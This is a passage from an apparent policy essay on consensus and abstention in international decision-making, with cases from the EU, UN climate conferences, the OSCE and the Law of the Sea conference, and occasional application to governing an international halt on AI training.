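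Bartoloni argues that the exemption should extend to the regulation. In a later case involving another Iranian bank, the Court stressed that the two acts belong to one coherent system and allowed people to claim damages over either. But a wider exemption would conflict with the duty not to obstruct. If one member kept importing a banned product from Russia, the product could move freely across the EU's internal market and get around the other members' import bans. The exempt government would have to stop that trade itself, or the others would have to restrict goods coming from its territory. In practice the exemption would be worth very little. Any ban that depends on everyone applying it, including an AI halt, would have this problem.

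Bartoloni suggests that this is why governments unhappy with sanctions prefer simple abstention, as Belgium did, or bargain over their content. When the EU planned to ban Russian oil in 2022, Hungary and other governments pressed for a temporary exception for oil arriving by pipeline. Such an exception is part of the sanctions text, so a government that relies on it isn't obstructing the sanctions.

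SWP (2024), a German foreign policy institute, reports that the "Group of Friends", member states that favour more majority voting, has committed to using constructive abstention more often. But governments that already want the EU to act faster are not usually the ones blocking it. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal commentary, concluded that the various forms of abstention offer some flexibility but have not led to majority voting. Abstention can help a government that is willing to stand aside, but it gives the other members no way to make an unwilling one do so.

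NATO has no abstention procedure, but a member can achieve much the same result by letting an operation go ahead without taking part, as Greece did over Kosovo. Greece did not need to make a declaration or invoke a treaty article.

### Leaving the room

Opening accession talks is another decision that cannot apply to only some EU members. In December 2023, Hungary's Viktor Orbán left the room so that the other leaders could open talks with Ukraine. *Constructive Absence* (Novak 2024) describes how he and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, had agreed on this in advance. Hungary still used its veto at the same summit to block a decision on aid for Ukraine.

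Orbán's absence was probably not an abstention in law. Article 235(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, like the rule for ministers, covers abstentions only by members who are present or represented, and he was neither. He also made no formal declaration, so it was not a constructive abstention either. Novak calls it "constructive absence" and argues that it was lawful and that the decision binds Hungary in full.

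His argument relies on the old principle that someone who could and should have spoken, but kept silent, has consented. The ICJ applied it in 1962 to a border dispute over the temple of Preah Vihear. Thailand had not objected for about 50 years to a map that placed the disputed territory in Cambodia, and the Court held that it had accepted the map. Novak adds that Hungary cannot challenge a decision on the ground that its own prime minister chose to walk out.

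The comparison with Thailand seems weak, because Thailand was silent for half a century and Orbán was out of the room for a single decision. Novak thinks an absence could still meet the test if it fitted the government's policy over a longer period, but Hungary's policy was to oppose the talks, which is an odd basis for inferring consent. The prior agreement is better evidence of consent, because Orbán knew what the others would decide in his absence and left to let them do so.

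Novak considers the manoeuvre legal, but he calls it "a fraud" in the sense that the summit's published conclusions gave a false impression of unity by not mentioning that Orbán had left. He also worries that governments would keep inventing procedures whenever the existing ones did not suit them. According to Novak, Scholz himself wanted to keep the manoeuvre for exceptional cases. If the EU wanted to use it regularly, Novak would amend Article 235(1) so that intentional absence had the same effect as abstention.

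Decisions by the heads of government of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) normally need the support of every member. Under CARICOM's *Article 28*, however, abstentions do not invalidate a decision if at least three quarters of the membership vote in favour, and a member that does not take part in the vote counts as abstaining. One government therefore cannot block a decision by staying away, but the decision fails if more than a quarter of the members do so.

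A state can also stay away permanently. France has never joined NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where the other allies discuss nuclear policy, because it insists on full autonomy over its nuclear weapons. According to FOI, France has not tried to impede the group's decisions, and its absence has made little difference to the group's work. The other allies know that France does not take part, so they don't have to work out after each meeting whether it agreed.

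Standing aside once does not commit a government to do so again. Hungary kept its veto over Ukraine's eventual membership, and The Loop's *Can the EU overcome Hungary’s veto on Ukrainian membership?* discusses ideas for getting around it, including an open debate about expelling Hungary. In December 2025, EU leaders agreed on a €90 billion loan to Ukraine that exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre told Kiorri that Hungary then moved to veto the arrangement it had agreed not to block. She thought this was the first time a member had done so.

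The European Council has also gone ahead without Hungary. Verfassungsblog's *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy* (2026) describes statements on Ukraine, issued from March 2025 onwards, that 26 of the 27 members endorsed. Hungary added no declaration, and it is not clear whether it formally abstained or the European Council's president proceeded without it. That may be tolerable for a political statement, but the article argues that decisions with practical effects need a firmer legal basis. The question is less pressing for now because Orbán has left office, though Slovakia has partly taken over Hungary's role.

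### Joining a consensus with reservations

When there is no vote, a government cannot abstain, but it can explain its position. In the General Assembly, it can do this before or after a text is adopted. Ebo and Prizeman give an example from 2013, when France and the United Kingdom joined the consensus on a resolution about disarmament and development. In their explanation, they supported much of the text but questioned its claim of a "symbiotic relationship" between the two subjects, since some developing countries were spending more on their armed forces.

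A government that dissociates itself from a passage, or from a whole text, goes further and indicates that it does not consider itself bound by any commitment in it. In July 2025, after a UN working group on the security of information and communications technologies had adopted its final report, the American delegate dissociated the United States from paragraphs 9, 12, 28 and 53(a). The delegate objected to references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, which the United States considered inconsistent with its sovereignty.

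Eleven states, among them China, Iran and Russia, had been less precise in the same group two years earlier. They complained about language on human rights, humanitarian law and gender. They also reserved the right to "interpret or reject" provisions that contradicted their national laws, policies or values, which left each state free to decide later which provisions those were.

In September 2024 Russia dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on international cooperation, after the UN General Assembly declined to act on an amendment it had proposed. Russia had announced that it would distance itself from the consensus if the Assembly did not include the amendment. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on it, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the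 Pact without a vote. Russia distanced itself above all from the provisions on disarmament, human rights and the role of non-governmental bodies in the UN. It also complained that states had not had enough time to negotiate the text paragraph by paragraph.

The United States could have blocked the report, because the working group could act only by consensus. Russia could only have forced a vote on the Pact, and after the result on its amendment it would almost certainly have lost.

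Ebo and Prizeman acknowledge the common complaint that dissociation encourages an "à la carte" approach, in which states pick the parts of an agreement they like. The reply is that reservations on the record let everyone else keep the text. This seems right for the 2025 report. Its other paragraphs did not depend on the four that the United States rejected, and without the option to dissociate, the other delegations might have had to delete those four or lose the report. The practice also did little harm in the case of the Pact, which was not legally binding. Russia would have been no more committed if it had voted against the Pact and lost.

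The complaint has more force when a text is a bargain. A government might persuade the others to weaken a paragraph in return for its support, wait for the chair to declare the text adopted, and then dissociate itself from that paragraph. The others would have gained nothing for their concession and could no longer withdraw it. Russia, by contrast, announced its intentions before the Assembly acted.

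Dissociation can also weaken a passage in later negotiations. UN delegates save time by reusing "agreed language", wording that states have already accepted by consensus. According to Ebo and Prizeman, negotiators are less likely to treat wording as agreed language if a state dissociated itself from it, or if it passed only by a vote. The four paragraphs stayed in the 2025 report, but a delegation that wants to reuse them may have to argue for them again.

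All of these texts were political documents. A state that joins the consensus on a treaty text can go further than dissociating itself, because it can later attach a reservation or decline to join the treaty. If a body can bind its members directly, a state that dissociates itself from a decision would probably still be bound by it unless the body's rules allowed otherwise. The EU's members needed a treaty article to release an abstaining state from a decision.

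## When can a chair declare consensus although a state objects?

Since 1992, chairs have several times declared a text adopted by consensus while a government was trying to stop it, mostly at UN climate conferences, and the decisions stood. This should not be possible if consensus means that nobody formally objects. Unlike governments that dissociate themselves from a text, these governments had not chosen to let it pass.

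### The chair's discretion

The chair decides whether consensus exists. InforMEA describes this ruling as partly subjective, because it rests on what delegates have expressed and on the chair's own sense of the meeting. By the final plenary, a chair has usually spent days asking delegations what they could accept. According to CDKN's *Building Consensus in the UNFCCC* (2013), governments at climate talks usually try to resolve known objections before the plenary, and meetings often pause for a few minutes so the delegations in dispute can "huddle".

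The chair presents the text, asks for objections and, seeing none, brings down the gavel. A delegation that wants to object raises its nameplate and waits for the chair to let it speak, so the chair controls whether the room hears the objection before the gavel falls. In a hall with almost 200 delegations, there may be only seconds between the chair's question and the gavel.

A single state can stop a text by objecting before the chair brings down the gavel, but afterwards it has to persuade other states to reopen a decision that most of them wanted.

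A government that the chair ignored can raise a point of order, which is a claim that the meeting is breaking its own rules. If the chair rules against it, the government can appeal, but the appeal goes to the same governments that have just seen its objection fail. At climate conferences, a simple majority decides the appeal under draft rule 34. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, found only a handful of such votes, all in subsidiary or temporary bodies and none at the main annual conference.

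Courts also offer an objecting state little help. Rajamani (2011), in *The Cancun Climate Agreements*, notes that governments can accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes under the climate convention, but few have done so, and that the conference's decisions are not formally legally binding unless the treaty gives them that force. An objecting government can still record its complaint in the meeting's report, ignore the decision, or obstruct the next meeting.

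### Why climate conferences have no vote to fall back on

In most UN bodies, a chair can put a disputed text to a vote. The chair of the Conference of the Parties (COP), the yearly meeting of governments that have joined the 1992 UN climate convention, cannot do this for most decisions. The convention required the first COP, in 1995, to adopt rules of procedure by consensus, and governments have never agreed on draft rule 42, which covers voting.

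The secretariat had proposed an ordinary rule that allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. According to Depledge, members of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, mainly Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, argued that substantive decisions should require consensus. They were taking advice from American lobbyists with links to the fossil fuel and car industries, who passed notes and whispered to delegates during meetings. The Argentine diplomat chairing the talks, Raúl Estrada Oyuela, eventually banned anyone without a government badge from the floor.

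Besides the oil exporters, a dispute over financial decisions was also an obstacle. Donor countries, especially the United States and France, wanted these decisions to require consensus, while developing countries wanted to vote on them. Negotiators were moving towards a compromise that required separate majorities of donors and recipients, but the United States and some EU countries blocked it. OPEC then proposed a three-quarters majority for all decisions, including financial ones. Donors could not accept this because they would always be outvoted.

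Governments have applied the draft rules, except rule 42, at every session since. National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making* quotes Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations at the 2026 conference, as saying that "you also need consensus to change consensus".

The convention allows amendments by a three-quarters vote, and in 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed using that power to add a voting rule to the treaty. Each government would have had to ratify the amendment, so the rule might have bound only some of the parties. The proposal never gathered enough support, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) records that governments set it aside again at the 2025 conference.

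A COP president who faces an objection can therefore change the text, suspend the meeting, drop the decision or declare it adopted anyway. Presidents have taken the last option from the start. In Berlin, Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, gaveled through the decision to launch the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol, while OPEC delegates were waving for her attention. The Moscow Times (2013) describes the practice as the chair deciding that a proposal has overwhelming support, which is much closer to the engineers' rough consensus than to the definitions in treaties.

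### Copenhagen and Cancún

At the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, six countries openly opposed the Copenhagen Accord, a political agreement that a smaller group of leaders had negotiated. The presidency did not overrule them. The conference "took note" of the Accord, acknowledging that the document existed without adopting it. The convention's secretariat then kept a list of governments that chose to associate themselves with it.

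A year later, the Cancún Agreements included much of the Accord, and this time only Bolivia objected. Its ambassador, Pablo Solón, openly opposed a text he thought would allow 4°C of warming. According to Third World Network, an organisation that follows the talks from the developing countries' side, he argued that there is no consensus if any state explicitly objects, however many are in favour.

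Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister who presided, promised that the record would show his objections and adopted the agreements. Climate Action's *Cancun agreement is ecocide says UN ambassador* quotes her ruling that "the rule of consensus does not mean unanimity" and that it gave no single delegation a veto. The American envoy, Todd Stern, supported her on different grounds, arguing that the climate talks had in practice worked by "general agreement rather than consensus".

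Solón's reply appears in Ecolomics International's *Cancun 2010 Analyses*: "It may be Bolivia tonight, but it could be any country tomorrow." The Bolivian Government (2010) called the result a "hollow and false victory" that the other countries had imposed without consensus. Bolivia threatened to go to court but never brought a case.

After the talks had nearly collapsed in Copenhagen, Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010) found that most participants were satisfied with an outcome that restored confidence in the process. Espinosa's ruling was hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of consensus, but it probably helped to keep the negotiations going.

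### Doha, and Russia's answer in Bonn

Two years later in Doha, the conference was due to add a second round of targets to the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for industrialised countries. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine disliked new restrictions on the use of surplus emission permits from the first round. The Qatari president of the conference, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah, brought down the gavel while Russia was making what Depledge calls an "unmistakable" request to speak.

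Al-Attiyah could have tried calling a vote, because the protocol allows governments to amend it by a three-quarters majority. Three opponents would almost certainly have lost. But the climate conferences have consistently avoided voting. In 1995 they even called a secret ballot on where to put the secretariat an "informal confidential survey".

Russia retaliated in June 2013 in Bonn, at a session of the body that prepares decisions on carrying out the convention. With Belarus and Ukraine, it demanded a new agenda item on how the climate talks make decisions, and it refused to let the meeting adopt an agenda without that item. The dispute took up the entire session.

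The developing countries' group, the G77 and China, tried to end the argument with a point of order asking the chair to move on to substantive work. Tomasz Chruszczow, the Polish chair, ruled that the speeches should continue. The group challenged his ruling, and he called a vote by show of hands. So many delegations abstained that the ruling stood. They probably did not know how to vote in a body that otherwise never votes.

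Russia got its agenda item at the next COP, in Warsaw. The item has led to little beyond yearly consultations held as a formality, and the amendment Russia had objected to stayed in place. Still, Russia had shown that a government with no legal remedy can cause problems for the governments that overrule it.

### Paris, Montreal and Baku

In December 2015 Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, declared the Paris Agreement adopted without acknowledging Nicaragua's request to speak. Nicaragua considered the agreement too weak and did not join until 2017.

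The biodiversity convention's rules have the same gap, because its members have never agreed on a voting rule for substantive decisions. In December 2022 they met in Montreal to adopt the Kunming-Montreal framework, whose targets include protecting 30 percent of land and sea by 2030. China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, presided. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has most of the Congo Basin rainforest, wanted a new fund to help pay for conservation. Its delegate told the meeting that his country could not support the framework as it stood.

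Huang brought down the gavel minutes later. Cameroon and Uganda protested on the Congo's behalf, but a legal adviser from the convention's secretariat said that the Congolese delegate had not made a formal objection, and the framework stood. Most listeners would have taken the delegate's "cannot support" as an objection. Because a chair can apply the requirement of a formal objection this literally, a delegate who wants to block a text should say "formally object".

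The climate conference in Baku in November 2024 had to set a new climate finance target. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, it set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035 for developing countries, with developed countries taking the lead. India thought this far too little and had asked to speak before the decision, but Mukhtar Babayev, Azerbaijan's environment minister, brought down the gavel first. India's delegate, Chandni Raina, then told the plenary that the adoption was stage-managed and that India opposed it. Several developing countries supported her, but the target remained.

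### Belém and Antalya

A year later in Belém, Brazil, the final plenary adopted a package that included indicators of progress in adapting to climate change. Several Latin American delegations had raised their flags before the gavel fell, because they thought late changes to the indicators had thrown away two years of expert work. Third World Network lists Colombia, Panama, Uruguay, Argentina, Paraguay and Sierra Leone among the countries that raised points of order.

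André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian president of the conference, offered to note their concerns in the report. Down To Earth's *COP30* reports that Colombia, Panama and Uruguay refused this. He then suspended the plenary for more than an hour. When it resumed, he said he regretted not having been told about the points of order, but that the secretariat had confirmed the decisions as adopted. He suggested more work on the indicators the following June. According to The Wire, the objectors accepted the decisions "in the spirit of multilateralism".

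This seems to have been an accident, whereas in Cancún Espinosa had heard the objection in full. The outcome was the same. Corrêa do Lago asked the secretariat to prepare best practices to make the process more predictable, and the group Colombia spoke for insisted that presidents must not in future declare items adopted without agreement.

By contrast, the next conference, in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, failed to reach consensus on the Antalya Pact. The Turkish and Australian presidency had proposed this pair of overarching decisions, which did not mention fossil fuels. Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026) quotes Murat Kurum, the Turkish environment minister who presided, telling delegates that nobody had got everything but "everyone can find themselves in this text", and that this too was what consensus meant.

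Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, formally objected on behalf of the European Union. The United Kingdom, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others also opposed the text. Kurum acknowledged the opposition and ruled that the conference had not adopted the decisions. Hindustan Times' *No deal* reports that this was the first climate summit since Copenhagen to fail to adopt its main political decision. The objections blocked the pact, but the conference still adopted a number of separate decisions, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports.

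A stronger text would probably have failed too. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report from unnamed sources that developing countries had warned the presidency not to include a voluntary plan to move away from fossil fuels, and that some would not have joined a consensus on it. Their account is openly critical of the EU. They also dispute the claim that 130 countries wanted the plan, because groups with more than 100 developing countries did not support it, but no vote was held to show which side had more support.

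Panama had asked during the talks for a route to simple-majority voting. Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, defended consensus by pointing to the Paris Agreement, but he also proposed seeking outside advice on reform. Discussion of the decision-making item that Russia had forced onto the agenda in 2013 again ended without agreement, and the item moved automatically to the next conference.

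### The G20 without the United States

The G20, a forum of large economies, has no treaty and no written rules of procedure. Its leaders customarily issue a declaration by consensus. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit of November 2025 over President Trump's accusation that South Africa was persecuting its white minority. Before the summit, it told the South African government that it opposed any declaration presented as the G20's agreed position without American consent.

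The leaders present adopted a declaration anyway, at the start of the summit rather than the end. Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president, spoke of overwhelming consensus. Argentina's foreign minister, who was in the room, said his government could not endorse the text, but he did not block its adoption.

Under the World Trade Organization's attendance rule, the American objection would not have counted, because the United States did not attend the meeting. The G20 has no such rule, so the United States could reasonably claim that the declaration lacked consensus, and South Africa could reasonably reply that a government cannot veto the declaration of a meeting it refuses to attend. As in Russia's case, the dispute then moved to a setting where the objector had more power. Days later, Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit, which the United States would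 host in Florida.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

In March 2013 a UN conference in New York met to finish a treaty regulating international sales of conventional weapons. The conference's rules required it to adopt the treaty by consensus. On the last day, 28 March, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text.

Mexico proposed adopting the treaty regardless. According to DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*, it argued that an overwhelming majority was ready to do so and that the UN had no established definition of consensus. Nigeria, Japan, Costa Rica, Chile and Colombia supported Mexico. Espinosa had taken the same position in Cancún.

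Russia's delegate then called the proposal "a manipulation of consensus" and opposed it categorically. The conference president, Australian diplomat Peter Woolcott, replied that, as he understood it, one state could block consensus and Russia was doing so. Iran added that everyone had to play by the rules. Woolcott concluded that there was no consensus.

Supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Russia had defended the right of three other governments to block the treaty, but it abstained rather than vote against it. A few months before Russia defended that right, the chair in Doha had ignored its request to speak.

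Woolcott's strict ruling delayed the treaty by less than a week, because the General Assembly could adopt it by vote. Espinosa had no other forum, and if she had accepted Bolivia's objection, the Cancún Agreements would probably have gone unadopted, like the Copenhagen Accord. A chair can respect an objection with much less risk to the agreement when another body can adopt it by vote, although this doesn't change what consensus means.

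### The legal argument

Rajamani distinguishes "imminent" from "express" opposition. In 1992 Jean Ripert, the French chair, declared the climate convention adopted while OPEC members and Malaysia were asking to speak, and Merkel did much the same in 1995. Opposition was imminent in both cases, since an objection was clearly coming but no state had yet made one. Bolivia's opposition in Cancún was express, because it had stated its objection before Espinosa ruled.

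A chair who declares consensus just before an expected objection can claim that nobody had formally objected. Doha, Paris, Baku and Belém fit this description. Montreal is disputed, because the Congolese delegate had already spoken and the argument was about whether his words amounted to a formal objection.

This is a weak moral defence because it rewards a chair for not looking up. DIPublico argues that refusing states the floor to create an appearance of consensus seems to be an abuse of office, and that chairs who do it presumably know that consensus is missing.

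Espinosa defended overriding Bolivia's express objection on the ground that consensus is not unanimity. The two rules differ in how they treat silence, but that difference does not apply to Bolivia, which had objected. Many states seem to have assumed that consensus gave an objector a veto, and her reading removes it. When governments first debated using consensus for the Law of the Sea conference, some insisted on keeping a vote in reserve because they feared that a small minority would block everything.

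Supporters of the chair's power can also appeal to practice, as the International Court of Justice did in its Namibia opinion. Climate conferences have adopted decisions over objections, and governments have generally treated those decisions as valid. But the record isn't consistent. Presidents gave way to objectors in Copenhagen and Antalya. At Katowice in 2018, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States blocked a text that would have "welcomed" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming. On Rajamani's reading, draft rule 23 lets a president announce decisions but not take or interpret them, which also counts against the chair's power.

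If some objections don't block consensus, someone has to decide how many would. A fixed number would amount to a voting rule, as DIPublico points out. Without a fixed number, a chair may treat an objection from China or the United States differently from the same objection from a small country. Negotiators would also have less reason to accommodate a single objecting state if the chair could later ignore it.

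Studies of the climate talks mostly criticise the chairs' improvisation rather than their motives. Rietig (2023), in *Unanimity or standing aside*, finds that chairs have used ad hoc rulings to limit the damage from treating consensus as unanimity, but that this has made the process less predictable. Better Climate Governance (2021) warns in a policy brief that governments whose objections the chair ignored may feel no ownership of the result and obstruct later talks, as Russia did. Vihma (2015), in *Climate of Consensus*, considered general majority voting politically unrealistic and wanted governments to recognise the presidency's leading role and make its best practices permanent.

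### Which states did chairs override?

| Meeting | Who opposed the text | How | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Six countries | Openly, before the ruling | Not adopted |
| Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia | Openly, before the ruling | Adopted |
| Doha, 2012 | Russia, with Belarus and Ukraine | Asked to speak | Adopted |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Iran, North Korea, Syria; Russia on procedure | Openly, before the ruling | Not adopted, then passed by the General Assembly |
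| Paris, 2015 | Nicaragua | Asked to speak | Adopted |
| Montreal, 2022 | Democratic Republic of the Congo | Said it could not support the text | Adopted |
| Baku, 2024 | India | Asked to speak, objected afterwards | Adopted |
| Belém, 2025 | Colombia, Panama, Uruguay and others | Raised flags | Adopted |
| G20, 2025 | United States | Objected in advance, stayed away | Adopted |
| Antalya, 2026 | EU, UK, Panama, Marshall Islands and others | Openly, before the ruling | Not adopted |

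The overridden states include Russia, India and the United States as well as Bolivia and Nicaragua, so weakness doesn't explain the pattern. Most were alone or nearly alone, and most had not formally objected in the room before the chair declared consensus, though Bolivia clearly had.

The other states could also carry out the decisions without Russia or India. Russia did not intend to take a target in the Kyoto Protocol's second commitment period, and India was not among the developed countries that were to take the lead on finance under the Baku decision. The Antalya text, by contrast, would have meant little as a common position without the EU.

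India's record supports this reading. In Glasgow in 2021, India, China and South Africa objected at the last minute to a call to phase out coal power, and the conference changed "phaseout" to "phase down" after a huddle in the plenary. A global call on coal needed the support of the countries that burn most of it. Three years later, in a dispute over finance, India could not get the floor in time to object. These are well-known disputes rather than a random sample, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

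Keeping an AI halt going requires the cooperation of every country able to train a very large model, but lifting it requires nothing from the governments that object, because the others could resume training without them. If chairs respect objections because they need the objecting states' cooperation, a chair who wanted to end the halt would have less practical reason to respect an objection than a chair asking states to cut emissions.

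### Consensus minus one

In January 1992 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which later became the OSCE, adopted a rule in Prague that explicitly lets the other states act without one state's consent in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violation" of CSCE commitments by that state. Diplomats call this "consensus minus one". The CSCE used it that July to suspend Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia.

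The rule applies only to a state that has violated its commitments, not one that merely holds an unpopular opinion. Rajamani notes that the exception has so far been aimed at parties in breach. It would not have covered Bolivia in Cancún. It permits only political steps that apply outside the offending state's territory. Rajamani finds a similar approach in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose parties dealt with Russia's non-compliance in 1995 without Russia's agreement.

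Consensus minus one still requires every other state to agree, so one loyal ally of the excluded state can block a decision. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the OSCE could not use the rule to suspend Russia as long as Belarus was willing to object.

A version of this rule for an AI halt could deny a government a say in lifting the halt if inspectors had found it training above the limit. Such a government might well want to keep the halt, because it would hold back rivals while the government kept training in secret. The drafters would have to decide who determines whether a violation has occurred. If that decision also required consensus, the suspected government could block it, unless its consent was not required at that stage either.

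## How did the Law of the Sea conference combine consensus with a vote held in reserve?

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which met from 1973 to 1982, let every state object to a consensus, whereas consensus minus one takes that right away from one offending state. But the conference kept a vote in reserve. It could vote on a question of substance only after formally deciding that it had exhausted all efforts to agree. For eight years it took no such vote. In the last week of April 1982 it used this procedure to adopt its convention against the wishes of the United States.

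### The problem in 1973

The conference had to write one convention on nearly every use of the sea, including the width of territorial waters, passage through straits, fishing, pollution, and mining the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. Developing countries, most of them in the Group of 77, could easily gather the two-thirds majority that UN treaty conferences normally required. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States, the Soviet Union and a few others had the largest navies, and Western companies had most of the technology for seabed mining. The governments of these countries were unlikely to join a convention the majority had written without them.

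Voting had also failed at the previous conference, in 1960, when a proposal on the width of the territorial sea fell one vote short. According to *Voting Procedures in United Nations Conferences for the Codification of International Law* (1975), a motion to reconsider the result then failed because it needed a two-thirds majority.

Pure consensus worried the developing countries because any maritime power could have blocked the convention. The compromise was a "gentleman's agreement", which the General Assembly recorded on 16 November 1973. The United Nations' *13th plenary meeting* (1973), a summary record from the conference's first session, gives the full text. Under the agreement, the conference was to do all it could to settle questions of substance by consensus, and to vote on them only after those efforts were exhausted. The stated reasons were that the problems of the oceans were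 closely connected, so states needed to consider them as a whole, and that the convention should win the widest possible acceptance.

Delegates differed over what they had agreed to and how much force it had. Kenya's delegate said that his government did not expect unanimous agreement on every point. Jamaica's delegate wanted the whole text in the record, because a partial quotation might give consensus too much weight and hide the need for rules on voting. *Voting Procedures* quotes an Ecuadorian delegate who thought the agreement had "indisputable moral force". Israel's delegation, according to *Will the Third Conference on the Law of the Sea Work* (1975), thought it had no legislative function and merely prepared the way for a proper rule.

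### A deadline for agreeing on the rules

The first session, in December 1973, ended without a rule on voting. The Soviet Union had proposed requiring nine tenths of the votes cast for substantive decisions, and others had suggested four fifths. The United States wanted the majority calculated from all the states taking part in a session, so that an abstention would make a text harder to adopt. Six African and Latin American delegations proposed a cooling-off period before any vote.

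The conference's president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, suggested more talks in New York and a final decision in Caracas by 27 June 1974, "if necessary by voting". The American delegate complained that the conference was resigning itself to a vote. Amerasinghe answered that the deadline would encourage governments to agree. Canada's delegate was angrier, and said his country would not go on negotiating indefinitely under an implied threat that certain delegations might stay away if they did not get their way.

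The delegates accepted the deadline and agreed that a simple majority could adopt the rules, unless the conference decided that the question was important enough to require a two-thirds majority. In the week of the deadline, the president cancelled a plenary meeting to allow more time for private talks, and *Le Monde* reported that the conference had adjourned indefinitely. But the delegates adopted the rules by consensus on 27 June, the last permitted day, according to the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure For the Third U.N. Conference* (1974). They attached the gentleman's agreement as an appendix.

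The climate conferences could adopt their rules only by consensus, so a government that wanted no voting rule could block one by continuing to object. In Caracas, a government that refused every compromise risked having the majority write the rule. If the governments in an AI halt left their voting rule for a later meeting, they would need to agree in advance on the majority required to adopt it.

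### How rule 37 worked

Rule 37 put the gentleman's agreement into practice. When a question of substance first came up for a vote, the procedure was as follows:

1. The president could defer the vote for up to ten calendar days, and had to do so if at least 15 representatives asked. This kind of deferral was available only once on each question.
2. The conference could also defer a vote at any time, for a period that it chose, by a simple majority of those present and voting.
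3. During a deferral, the president had to make every effort to bring about general agreement, with help from a steering body called the General Committee, and report back before the time ran out.
4. If there was still no agreement, the conference had to determine that it had exhausted all efforts to reach one. This took the same majority as a decision of substance.
5. After the president announced a vote, at least two working days had to pass before it took place.

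The majority required for a decision of substance was itself a compromise. A text needed the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, as in ordinary UN practice, and also of more than half of all the states participating in the session. Suppose 150 states took part and 60 abstained. Without the second condition, a text could pass by 60 votes to 30, with the support of only 40 percent of the participants. The second condition raised the number needed to 76. Spain had suggested counting abstainers as "present and voting" instead, which would have raised it to 100.

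An earlier draft of the rule, reproduced in *Voting Procedures*, made voting easier. The vote would have followed within two days of the deferral period, and unless someone objected, the conference would not have had to decide whether to proceed. The final rule required that decision every time.

The finding in step 4 required the same majority as the text itself, so states able to block the finding could usually have defeated the text anyway. But the finding also gave governments a chance to delay the vote without opposing the text. A government might be willing to vote for a text and still think that another week of talks could bring in an important opponent.

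### Texts written by chairs

Rule 37 regulated voting, but delegates still needed a text to agree on. At the third session, in 1975, the conference asked the chair of each of its three main committees to write an "informal single negotiating text". The United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text Part I* (1975), by the chair of the seabed committee, is dated 7 May, two days before the session closed. Amerasinghe later wrote a text on settling disputes, which he revised for the United Nations' *Revised single negotiating text (part IV)* (1976).

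No government had approved these texts, and delegations could still propose changes, but the texts changed who had to win support. While delegations were working from competing proposals, the supporters of each proposal had to win everyone else over. Once a chair had put an article into a single text, the chair's wording stayed in place unless a government that disliked it built support for changing it.

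The Final Act, the official account of the conference, records that the president and the committee chairs then merged the texts into one in 1977, working as a team that became known as the Collegium (United Nations, 1982). In 1978 delegates identified seven problems that still divided them and gave each to a negotiating group. The countries most concerned formed the core of each group, but any delegation could attend. The Collegium revised the text several times as these talks went on, and in 1981 the conference made it the official draft.

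The Collegium used criteria set by delegates to decide which changes to the composite text to accept. In practice, it looked for changes that had widespread and substantial support and improved the chance of consensus. The chairs therefore had a good deal of discretion years before the conference adopted the final text.

### The package deal

The conference treated all the articles as one package, which each state would accept or reject as a whole. A landlocked country might care little about seabed mining but want guaranteed access to the sea. A naval power might accept wider coastal zones in exchange for free passage through straits. Each state had a reason to accept articles it disliked, because removing one might mean losing another it wanted.

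A package deal is hard to combine with reservations, which let a state join a treaty but exempt itself from part of it. Article 309 therefore forbade reservations unless another article expressly allowed them. According to a footnote in the draft, this rule was based on the assumption that the conference would adopt the convention by consensus. In April 1982 Turkey argued that the assumption no longer held, because there was no consensus on several provisions. The objection was reasonable, since the main reason for holding a government to the whole package is that it agreed to it, and an outvoted government has not.

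Because the convention was a package, negotiators could settle hundreds of articles and still lose the whole convention over one part. By 1981 that part was clearly Part XI, on the deep seabed, which gave the International Seabed Authority a mining company, the Enterprise, and capped seabed production. Developing countries wanted all of humanity to share the benefits of seabed mining. Some also exported the same metals from mines on land and feared the competition.

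Ronald Reagan's new administration reopened Part XI in early 1981. Álvaro de Soto of Peru, who chaired the Group of 77, later said that the conference had been close to finishing in August 1980 and had then lost a full year waiting for one delegation to review its policy. The American negotiator, Leigh Ratiner, remembered it differently, saying that the real exchange of views his government had sought began on 21 April 1982 and ended at midnight the same day.

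### April 1982

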